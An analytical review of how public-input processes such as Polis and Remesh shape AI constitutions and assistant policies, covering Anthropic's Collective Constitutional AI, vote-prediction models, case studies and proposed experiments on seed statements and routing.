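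The same happened with an example of agreement. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which prints the two constitutions together, lists the principle on human rights and fair treatment as one that resembles Anthropic's. The team had adapted the seed from Anthropic's constitution, so the resemblance is unsurprising. The votes show that participants accepted the idea, but not that the public arrived at it independently.

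This also weakens the claim that the Public constitution was largely "self-generated". Huang and colleagues name one exception, a principle based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But the principles on torture and human rights came from Anthropic's constitution through the seed statements, and Anthropic had taken them from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

However, the seeds account for only a small part of the similarity between the constitutions. The team estimated that about half of the concepts overlap. If that means half of the 75 principles, removing the five that came from Anthropic through the seeds would lower the overlap to about 46 per cent, and removing all nine would lower it to no less than about 43 per cent.

 

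Some of the clearest differences between the two documents came from participants. For example, none of the seed statements mentions disability, but three statements participants submitted about accessibility passed the cut-off and became a principle.

### How the trained model differed

Anthropic trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. They performed almost equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the Public model and 72.4 for the Standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). In a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the especially large reduction in disability bias.

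The Public model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum than the Standard model's. The team attributes this to the Public model declining more often to give an opinion. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the paper reports a small, barely statistically significant advantage for the Standard model, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

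The team asked both models whether they agreed with the principle of not giving information without high confidence in it, which the conveners had written as a seed. The Public model agreed, and the Standard model replied that it didn't have principles in that sense. Huang and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the models differed in line with their constitutions, but it is weak evidence that the public's own ideas changed the model. A participant's idea may have had a more visible effect. The Public model, whose constitution favours the least scary response, declined to tell a scary story about death, and the Standard model told one.

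A principle can be in the constitution without having much influence on the model. The team used the same database of harmful prompts to train both models, and Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Seeds about aggression, torture and racism may therefore have affected more of the training than participants' principles about convenience or accessibility. This is a guess, because the evaluations of the two models didn't measure the effect of individual principles.

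### Later criticism and a successor

Gelauff cites the exercise as one of several in which researchers presented Polis' groups as a finding about a public. The team had already done part of what Gelauff later advised by cleaning the data and publishing its calculations. But the picture of the two groups in Anthropic's post uses the uncleaned data.

Huang and colleagues also note that the principles are abstract. People can agree that an AI system should be fair and still disagree about what it should do in a given case, so the high consensus scores may hide disputes. The team found a median gap of about 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement on a statement, and suggested that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That median is for the 275 statements left after moderation, many of which concern qualities such as honesty and kindness that few people oppose.

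Huang and colleagues propose improving the process by showing participants examples of model behaviour, letting them deliberate with each other, and giving them templates or more specific questions. Specific questions would make the answers easier to apply, but would also give the conveners more control over the agenda than the 21 seed statements did.

CIP ran the exercise as part of its Alignment Assemblies, a series of experiments in using public input to guide AI. A follow-up project, collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI*, lets communities define their own AI models and generate constitutions from their members' contributions and poll results. The people who set up a model can describe its goals and principles themselves, so they face the same choice of what to write before anyone else votes.

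## Case report: collective dialogues on Remesh

Remesh is a commercial platform that relies on the kind of specific questions Huang and colleagues proposed. Conveners ask a group a series of open questions in what the company calls a collective dialogue. According to Konya and colleagues, the United Nations has run more than 60 of these dialogues since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. Andrew Konya works at Remesh and is the first author of three of the main papers on the method, so much of the evidence comes from the company.

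### From question to percentage

The convener first writes a discussion guide, which sets the order of messages, polls and open questions. Participants answer each open question and vote on a small sample of other people's answers, and a model predicts the missing votes. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that Remesh uses the cast and predicted votes to calculate what percentage of participants agree with each answer, overall and within each demographic group.

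The same paper describes a typical dialogue as having about 30 open questions, 30 messages and five polls. Konya and colleagues describe about ten open questions over 15 to 60 minutes. Ten questions fit that length better, since 30 at three minutes each would take 90 minutes.

In a live dialogue, everyone answers at the same time. After each question, participants see what share of the group agreed with their answer, along with a selection of other answers. The convener sees the results for every answer and can add a question that wasn't in the guide. Predicted votes therefore affect the dialogue as it happens. A convener might pursue an answer because it seems popular, even though most of the votes for it are the model's predictions.

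Conveners can also leave a dialogue open for several days. Participants then vote on the answers of people who joined before them, and don't see the group's results. Early answers have more time to collect votes, as seeds do on Polis. A live dialogue avoids this because all the answers to a question arrive within a few minutes.

### Questions in place of seeds

Ovadya (2023) describes two inputs to any system of this kind, the prompt and the group of people who respond to it. Remesh does not need seed statements, so participants get their first idea of what is relevant from the convener's question and any background material before it.

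A question on Remesh can have more influence than a seed on Polis, because participants vote on seeds but not on questions, and an unpopular seed will rank low in the report. In one dialogue, the organisers asked how an AI assistant should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or there is widespread debate. The policy the project produced has a section on conflicting vaccine information. Participants supplied ideas for that section, but the organisers had already decided that the subject needed attention. A participant who found the premise misleading could say so in an answer, but everyone else would still have to respond to the same question.

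Background material also reaches everyone, whereas a seed influences only the people who see it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, which covers the vaccine project and two other projects, acknowledges that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the legitimacy of the process. It lists the choice of educational material and questions among the facilitators' most important decisions.

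Remesh also offers conveners language models that suggest better wording for questions and simulate a dialogue with the target population. The simulation can reveal confusing questions. It also shows the convener the likely answers in advance, and the convener could then change the questions if those answers are unwelcome.

On Remesh, sampling and prediction together serve as routing. A statement that Polis seldom shows keeps a score near the starting value, but a Remesh answer that few people saw still has an actual or predicted vote from everyone, because the model fills in the missing ones. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether an answer had 200 real votes or ten.

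### How the software predicts a vote

Polis fills gaps with column averages, but Remesh tries to predict what each person thinks. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced a model for this called STUMP, which combines a language model with a latent factor model, a method similar to matrix factorisation. Konya and colleagues give the version that the social media platform X uses for Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts:

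predicted vote = μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ

An agreement counts as 1 and a disagreement as −1. The first term is the general tendency to agree, iₚ is the person's own tendency, and iₛ is the statement's popularity. The last term multiplies the person's position on the main line of division by the statement's slant.

Suppose the statement is "Cats suit small flats". The general tendency to agree is 0.1, Ana's own tendency is 0.1 and the statement's popularity is 0.2, which add up to 0.4. Ana is a dog person with a position of 0.8, and the statement has a slant of −0.9 towards the cat people. Multiplying her position by the slant gives −0.72, so her predicted vote is −0.32, a disagreement. A cat person with a position of −0.8 and the same tendency to agree would have a predicted vote of 1.12, an agreement.

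Such a model can't place a new answer until some people have voted on it. A language model can help by comparing the new answer's wording with that of earlier answers. STUMP can also apply what it learns from one group, subject or language to another, so its prediction about one participant may partly reflect how other people voted in a different dialogue.

Konya, Qiu and colleagues report that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as people and answers are added. If 300 people each write one answer and vote on 20, they cast 6,000 of 90,000 possible votes, or about 7 per cent. With 1,000 people, 20 votes each cover only 2 per cent of a million possible votes. They claim that the model can fill in the rest equally well. They demonstrated this in tests of STUMP, and it depends on opinions having patterns that the model can learn. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* treats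 Remesh and Polis as the same problem, but its algorithms decide which statements each person votes on and do not fill in individuals' missing votes.

### One policy from first question to final vote

In 2023 OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI supported a test of whether Remesh dialogues could produce rules for AI assistants. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes three policies, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks to develop, cost around $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans in three dialogues.

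The policy on medical advice began with the question of how AI assistants should handle requests for such advice. In the first dialogue, 250 people read background material, discussed their experiences and the trade-offs, and proposed rules. The team ranked each answer by its lowest agreement in any demographic group, using categories such as age, gender, religion, race and political party.

GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into draft clauses. The team gave it two sample clauses to imitate. One told the AI to "maintain the highest epistemic standards", and the finished policy on wars has a clause headed "Epistemic transparency". Few members of the public would use the word "epistemic", so the samples may have influenced the drafts, much as seeds influence what people write on Polis.

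The team then scored how well the participants' answers supported each clause:

justification = how strongly an answer implies the clause × the answer's lowest agreement in any group

In an example about vaccines, the model's draft clause required the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The participant's supporting answer mentioned reputable sources, but only for users who clearly intended to make a decision about their health, and did not mention links or peer review. GPT-4 still rated the implication at 0.8. The answer's lowest agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48.

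GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators kept 7 to 15. Experts from the facilitators' personal networks then reviewed the draft. One doctor objected that it referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and suggested ranking sources by reliability, from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. The team added the ranking as a new clause.

Another 250 people read the revised policy, raised concerns and gave reasons for and against it. The team made further changes and compiled the most widely shared reasons. In the last dialogue, 1,000 people read the policy and these reasons, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

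| Stage | Who could add ideas | Who could drop ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and background | Facilitators | Facilitators |
| First dialogue | Participants, in reply to the questions | Nobody directly, but votes and predictions set the ranking |
| Drafting | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the facilitators |
| Expert review | Experts, through the facilitators | Experts, through the facilitators |
| Second dialogue | Participants, through the facilitators | Participants, through the facilitators |
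| Final vote | Nobody | Nobody |

Overall, 75 per cent of participants supported the policy, as did at least 70 per cent of every demographic group. The doctor's order of reliability got 64 per cent support, the second-lowest of the 11 clauses. The clause stayed in the policy because the final vote only measured support.

The other two policies had slightly more support, at 78 per cent for the one on vaccines and 81 per cent for the one on wars. Vaccines were the hardest test of whether the method could bridge a political divide, and 87 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans supported the policy. But many of its clauses are cautious, such as advising users to consult a medical professional, which 94 per cent supported, and people who disagree about vaccines can still agree on how an assistant should talk about them.

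The sample was also skewed towards approval. Only 26 per cent of the final group on medical advice were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Support was 54 per cent among the more concerned and 87 per cent among the more excited. Reweighting the answers to match Pew's figures gives overall support of about 66 per cent instead of 75. More participants also supported a policy after voting on its clauses than before, so the result partly depends on when the question is asked.

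Each policy drew on about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. The paper doesn't give the number of predicted votes, but its totals allow an estimate. Every answer came from a dialogue with at least 250 people, so there were at least about 5,000 × 250 = 1.25 million possible votes. Even if every recorded vote was an agree or disagree vote on one of these answers, people cast at most about 8 per cent of the possible votes, so the model must have predicted more than 90 per cent of the votes used in the ranking that GPT-4 worked from. The approval figures don't rely on predicted votes, because the final group voted on the clauses directly.

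### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues used a similar process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations. About 100 people took part in three separate rounds: one for Israeli Jews, one for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and one for Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 then took part in a joint round.

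The organisers shared control of the agenda more widely than most Polis conveners do. Representatives of all sides reviewed every message and question before participants saw it, and later reviewed the statements that went to a final vote. Israeli Jews had named justifying the attack of 7 October as a red line, and some people worried that this would forbid any discussion of its causes. In discussion between rounds, they agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but explaining why it happened would not.

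ALLMEP's own work also influenced the questions. In the joint round, the organisers asked for demands to world leaders and messages to people in the region because ALLMEP and its members could use both. Participants might have agreed on other things that ALLMEP could not act on, but the questions gave participants less reason to mention them.

Language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the participants' answers into collective statements. In the separate rounds, the models' instructions in both Hebrew and Arabic included "there is lasting peace and security in the region" as an example of a desired outcome. The team later compared the statements from these rounds and found that the groups shared a commitment to peace and a vision of safety. Peacebuilders would probably have mentioned peace and safety anyway, but using the same example for both groups could have made their statements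 more alike. The instructions for the joint round contained no such example.

To choose the answers for the model to condense, the team used two definitions of a bridging statement and kept any answer that met either. The first was that predicted and cast votes put agreement above a threshold in every demographic group. Konya and colleagues recognised that one wrong prediction about a small group could exclude a good answer, so they added a second definition based on the Community Notes model:

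distance = √(slant² + (2 − popularity)²)

A short distance meant that a statement was popular and had little slant towards any side. But the target of 2 for popularity is so high that slant often has little effect on the distance. A statement with no slant and a popularity of 0.6 has a distance of 1.40. One with a slant of 0.5 and a popularity of 0.7 has a distance of 1.39, so it ranks slightly higher.

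In the final vote, every participant voted on every collective statement, so no votes were predicted. On the side that agreed least with each statement, agreement ranged from 90 to 94 per cent for the five demands to world leaders and from 84 to 96 per cent for the five messages to residents. The lowest figure was for a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion. The participants had chosen to work for peace, and Konya and colleagues warn against applying the results to Israelis and Palestinians in general.

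Participants also ranked the statements, and the rankings show that agreement scores are a poor guide to priorities. The demand with the highest minimum agreement was to include civil society in peacebuilding discussions, as might be expected from a group of civil society peacebuilders. But the top-ranked demand was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. It scored 0.88 on a scale that gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. No other demand scored above 0.33. To reach 0.88, it must have been the first choice of at least 76 per cent of participants, averaged across the three groups.

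Konya and colleagues note that people agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones, so ranking by agreement may favour statements too general to use. They also withheld the separate results for each side, in case someone used them to deepen divisions. This protects the participants and their work, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the predictions performed for each group.

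### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, now uses Remesh for a recurring survey of attitudes to AI. The project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes with participants recruited through the survey company Prolific. Some questions recur in every round to track changes. Research labs, AI companies, governments and other partners can submit questions, which the project helps them design. On Polis, by contrast, an outside organisation can join a conversation and submit a statement, but participants may never see it or may vote it down.

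*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) covers seven rounds of 971 to 1,280 participants each. It scores how closely a sample matches the world's population, where 1 is a perfect match. The rounds score above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 on average for the combination of country, gender and age. A score of 0.34 means that about 66 per cent of the sample's weight is in the wrong combinations.

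The seventh round had 1,022 people from 65 countries, or about 16 per country. If each person voted on a small sample of answers, most answers would get only a few real votes from any one country. A claim that people in every country agree on something would then depend largely on the model's predictions.

### Can a prediction stand in for a vote?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the method used to find it. In their view, polls, Polis and Remesh each give a reasonable but fallible picture of what a group wants. They consider such pictures useful for exploring opinions and finding common ground, but warn against treating them as binding decisions. Grossi's objection that imputation gives people views they never expressed supports the same warning, because even a perfect prediction of someone's vote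 would not mean that the person had agreed to anything.

Revel and Pénigaud cite an accuracy of about 75 to 80 per cent for STUMP. Neither the paper on AI policies nor the one on peacebuilders reports accuracy for its own dialogues, either overall or for minorities within them.

An accuracy of 80 per cent could do little harm or a lot, depending on who the errors affect. Suppose the model gets one vote in five wrong at random, whether the true vote is an agreement or a disagreement. Then

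predicted agreement = 0.2 + 0.6 × true agreement

An answer with 90 per cent support appears to have 74 per cent, and one with 30 per cent appears to have 38. The order stays the same, but popular and unpopular answers look more alike. A results screen in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* is consistent with this. It lists 11 answers about vaccine information, each with 55 per cent agreement overall and between 46 and 63 per cent in every demographic group. One says that the AI should provide all available information, and another says that it should avoid the topic. Participants may really have been torn between the two, but errors in prediction could produce the same pattern.

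Errors that fall mainly on a minority are more serious. Suppose a tenth of participants belong to a minority group, and 20 per cent of that group agree with an answer, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. A model that predicts agreement from everyone would be right for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of participants, close to the accuracy cited for STUMP. But it would be wrong about 80 per cent of the minority, and would present an answer that most of them reject as a unanimous bridging statement. STUMP is more sophisticated than this, but its overall accuracy can't rule out a milder version of the same error. Lequeu and colleagues, whose data included Remesh consultations, likewise found that accuracy on individual votes was a poor indicator of how well a model preserved the collective result.

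A final vote without predictions, as in both case studies, is the best safeguard. If the model wrongly predicts that a minority supports an idea, members of that minority can vote against the resulting statement. But the vote can't correct the opposite mistake, because an answer that the model wrongly ranks low never reaches the ballot. Conveners could test for this by adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked answers to the final vote. They could also hide some votes from the model, have it predict them, and publish its accuracy for each demographic group.

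## What experiments show about order, exposure and summaries

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to different seed statements or routing rules on Polis or a similar platform. Gelauff concludes that without a controlled trial it is hard to tell what causes the patterns in the 119 conversations. The closest experiments varied the summary people read after a deliberation, the comments they saw, a task they did before writing, or the ratings shown beside a comment.

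### Three ways to summarise a deliberation

In an MIT master's thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample to compare three algorithms that reduce a large discussion to a few comments for policymakers. One was Polis' clustering analysis. Another, which aims to cover every perspective, came from computational social choice, the field that produced the proportional lists of Halpern, Kehne and colleagues.

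The third algorithm used abstract argumentation, a method that records which statements attack each other. "Dogs are more loyal than cats" attacks "Cats are more loyal than dogs", so the two can't belong to the same consistent point of view. In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues combine this idea with votes to pick representative, consistent points of view. This is probably the method Venkat tested.

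Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice algorithm consistently did better than Polis' method. Venkat's abstract omits the sample size, the size of the advantage and the argumentation method's results, so it shows which of the two methods did better but not by how much.

The result also concerns only the last step, after people have written statements and voted. A summary can't include a view that nobody wrote down, and participants who feel well represented may not notice the gap. The measure suits proportional lists better than bridging statements. A dog person may feel better represented by a list containing "Dogs are more loyal" than by "Pets should come from shelters", even if only the second has support from both groups. So the result doesn't show that Polis misidentifies common ground.

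Summaries by language models can make the order of statements matter again. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* warns that such summaries may under-represent minorities and depend on the order of the input. Its dataset contains opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, and 4,500 people's judgments of summaries. If a convener gives a model the statements from a Polis conversation in order of submission, the seeds will usually come first. Summarizing the statements in several shuffled orders and comparing the results would show whether order affects the summary.

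### Ten comments out of 1,317

Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, studied how the selection of comments affects readers. They showed 460 American participants one of four sets of ten comments for each of two *New York Times* articles, a restaurant guide and a political opinion piece. The control set followed the newspaper's order, and the other three contained the comments that software rated highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

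The table gives average ratings for the political article, which had 1,317 comments in all.

| Readers' rating | Newspaper's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |
| Likely to be hostile to newcomers | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |

The gains in informativeness are a little over half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for such a brief exposure. Unlike the gains in interest, they remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Readers who saw constructive comments also rated the commenters' attitude to Republican voters higher, at 2.62 on a five-point scale compared with 2.24 in the control group. Personal stories made no significant difference for the political article. For the restaurant guide, the selection of comments significantly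 affected only informativeness.

The assignment may have been looser than in an ordinary randomised trial. According to the paper, participants "applied randomly" to one of the four conditions, and the researchers removed extra entries from people who had completed more than one.

The four groups read different comments, so the experiment tested selection as well as order. That makes it more relevant to Polis, where routing determines which few statements many participants see before they leave. But Saltz and colleagues measured impressions of a comment section after a minute or two of reading. Their participants didn't vote on the comments, so the study can't show whether the selection would have changed opinion groups or bridging statements.

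A better impression can also have drawbacks. Revel and colleagues caution that ranking comments by civility or similar qualities may make legitimate viewpoints less visible. Polis' formula poses a similar risk because it favours statements that people agree with. A participant who sees mostly popular statements may find the conversation pleasant and underestimate how much others disagree.

### Reading before writing

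In *Crafting Policy Discussion Prompts as a Task for Newcomers*, McInnis, Leshed and Cosley (2018) tested whether working with other people's comments improves what newcomers write. They recruited 453 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to discuss the site's policy on whether clients who reject a piece of work should still pay part of the fee.

In one experiment, some participants turned two existing comments into a discussion question before entering a simulated forum, while others did a simpler task. The researchers varied how much the two comments disagreed, how much instruction participants received, and whether they wrote a new question or improved an old one. Many produced acceptable questions, especially when the instructions were clear and the comments disagreed. But the exercise had no effect on how well participants reasoned in their own comments or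 how closely they kept to the topic. People who received no instructions wrote longer comments, possibly because they had put less effort into the first task.

This is weak evidence about seeds. Everyone could read existing comments in the forum before posting, so no group wrote without examples. The researchers also measured the quality of comments more than the range of ideas. They expected people who improve a text to be influenced by its style and by earlier writers' thinking, but this was an assumption behind the design, not a result.

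It is still unclear whether example ideas narrow what people propose on Polis. The advice in *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* is based on experience, and the team behind Anthropic's public constitution didn't randomly assign participants to see seeds or not. The experiment on job values that Salganik and Levy cite gave people answers to choose from, which restricts them more than examples do.

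To test whether seeds narrow a discussion, a researcher could show a random half of the participants seeds about cats and dogs before asking everyone for a statement. Coders who didn't know what each person had seen would count the statements on other subjects. If those made up 40 per cent of statements without seeds and 15 per cent with them, the seeds narrowed the discussion. Seeds could also raise that share, because Polis asks people to add what is missing.

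### When people can see earlier votes

Many websites display a comment's score before readers rate it. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that manipulated these scores on a social news site. A positive score made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely. If 10 in 100 readers would otherwise have rated a comment positively, about 13 would do so after seeing a positive score. Positive scores also raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. The effect varied by topic.

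Negative scores had no such lasting effect. MIT News reports that they attracted more negative ratings, but also a larger number of positive ones from readers who wanted to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the overall result path dependence, meaning the final rating depends partly on what early raters did.

Polis doesn't show a tally before people vote, so participants can't copy a visible score. Early votes still create path dependence by changing how often later participants see a statement. Muchnik and colleagues found that readers of the news site corrected poor scores by voting comments up. This correction is missing on Polis, because participants don't know that a statement received poor early votes and the priority formula makes them less likely to see it.

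The experiment applies more directly where people can see what others think. Remesh shows participants in live dialogues the results after each question, and the organisers of Austria's Klimarat put the council's name before its seed statements. Polis' map can show people which group they belong to. The 32 per cent figure doesn't apply to the label or the map, though, because neither is a score.

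Other people's opinions don't always have much influence. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, summarises three experiments with discussion groups. The group's opinion affected individual opinions on only four of 34 questions. If the researchers used the conventional 5 per cent threshold for each question, chance alone would produce about two such results.

Discussion can still change who agrees with whom. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online deliberative polls across 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. They compared people's order on each question, from least to most supportive, before and after discussion, using

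τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose Ana supports pet shelters more than Ben, and Ben more than Chloe. If Ben overtakes Ana after a discussion but both stay ahead of Chloe, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. On 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other, people who took part in discussions had a lower τ than people who only answered the surveys.

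This matters for Polis because its groups depend on who agrees with whom. If exposure to other views changes that, different seeds or routing could alter the groups by changing people's opinions, as well as which opinions the software measures. But reading a short statement is a much weaker experience than a structured discussion, so the effect on Polis may be small.

### The routing fault as a natural experiment

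From March 2025 to July 2026, a fault made Polis draw statements with equal probability. Because the fault was unrelated to the subject of any conversation, comparing conversations from that period with others could provide evidence about routing without a new trial. Gelauff proposed this comparison in August 2026, and nobody appears to have published it yet.

A conversation's date and host only suggest whether the fault affected it. The votes are a better test, because participants can't choose their next statement. If one statement has ten agreements and another has ten disagreements, and a participant who has seen neither then votes on one of them, the formula makes the popular statement 121 times as likely to come first. In a dozen such cases, the unpopular statement would come first about six times if both were equally likely, but even once would be unusual under the formula.

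The comparison should exclude conversations that ran across the start or end of the fault, and those that showed all the seeds first. It should focus on open-ended conversations. Routing has little effect in exhaustible ones, which can therefore reveal other changes over the same period:

effect of equal draw = change in open-ended conversations − change in exhaustible conversations

If the share of disagree votes on participant statements rises by 8 percentage points in open-ended conversations during the fault and by 2 points in exhaustible ones, the estimated effect is 6 points. The same calculation would work for how evenly votes are spread over statements, how often seeds rank among the top bridging statements, and how many votes go to statements with a bad start. The last should change most, so it would also show whether the comparison can detect an effect at all.

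Changes in the groups would be harder to detect. Polis reported two groups in about 75 per cent of Gelauff's conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 65 per cent, an analyst would need about 330 conversations from each period, more than Gelauff's whole collection of 271. The millions of votes don't help, because each conversation has only one set of groups.

Conveners, subjects and recruitment may also have changed in 2025, and participants may have begun to write more statements with language models. Other software updates may have come at the same time as the fault. Comparing exhaustible and open-ended conversations helps only if such changes affected both kinds equally. The fault might also have moved some conversations from one kind to the other, so the analyst should classify them by something routing can't affect, such as whether the convener closed submissions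 in advance.

Conversations on separate copies of the software, such as the one held by the Slovak organisation DEMDIS, would provide another check. If the votes show that the DEMDIS copy kept the formula, its conversations can indicate what would have happened without the fault. The repair in July 2026 offers a further test, since any effect of the equal draw should disappear afterwards. That test would require newer exports, because the votes in Gelauff's collection end before the repair.

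### What a decisive trial would look like

A trial could recruit people from one population and divide them at random between two sets of seeds and two routing rules. In a conversation about pets, one set might have 15 seeds about cats and dogs and five about landlords, and the other set might reverse those numbers. Some conversations with each set would use Polis' formula to choose which statements to show, and the rest would pick statements at random with equal probability.

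Each of the four combinations would need several separate conversations. With only one of each, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the seeds or from chance variation between conversations. Five conversations per combination, of 300 people each, would require 6,000 participants. At the cost per person of developing the Remesh policies for AI assistants, the total would be roughly $40,000.

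Participants given different seeds must be in separate conversations, because otherwise they would see each other's statements. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) similarly assigned people to conditions at random, then formed discussion groups of three only from people in the same condition. The initial survey covered only people's positions on the policy, so that the questions wouldn't prompt reflection.

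All 20 conversations should open at the same time and recruit at the same pace. Moderators should follow the same written rules without knowing which routing rule applies, and the software should log every draw. Language models could help test the design beforehand. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* uses simulated participants to study how to show voters a representative range of arguments. A test with simulated participants could expose software faults, but it could not establish how real people respond to seeds.

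After the conversations close, every participant would vote on the same final list, and so would a new sample from the same population who had seen none of the conversations. The list would contain the leading bridging statements from all the conversations, with duplicates merged, and a random selection of lower-ranked statements. Researchers could then separate several ways seeds might matter.

| Difference between the two seed sets | Likely explanation |
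|---|---|
| Groups differ, but not when recalculated without the seeds | The votes on the seeds themselves shaped the map |
| Groups still differ without the seeds | Participants wrote different statements, or voted differently on similar ones |
| Participants vote differently on the final list | The conversation changed their opinions |
| The new sample rejects one set's bridging statements | The agreement was specific to those conversations |

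Researchers could compare the bridging statements by counting how many of the ten highest-scoring ideas each pair of conversations shares. Suppose pairs with the same seeds share six ideas on average, and pairs with different seeds share three. A computer can test whether chance could produce this gap by reassigning the seed labels in every possible way. There are 252 ways to divide the ten conversations under one routing rule into two sets of five, and 252 × 252 = 63,504 ways for both rules. If fewer than 5 per cent of these produce a gap of at least three, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same method works for routing, with the seeds held constant.

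Groups from different conversations contain different people, so researchers would compare which statements divide the groups within each conversation. They could measure how far those groups disagree on each statement in the final list. If statements about cats and dogs divide the groups under one set of seeds and statements about landlords divide them under the other, the convener's choice of seeds determined which dispute the software reported.

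The result might depend on the subject. People with firm opinions about pets may need little guidance, while people deciding how a chatbot should behave may rely more on the examples they see. The organisers should therefore run the trial on at least one familiar and one unfamiliar subject.
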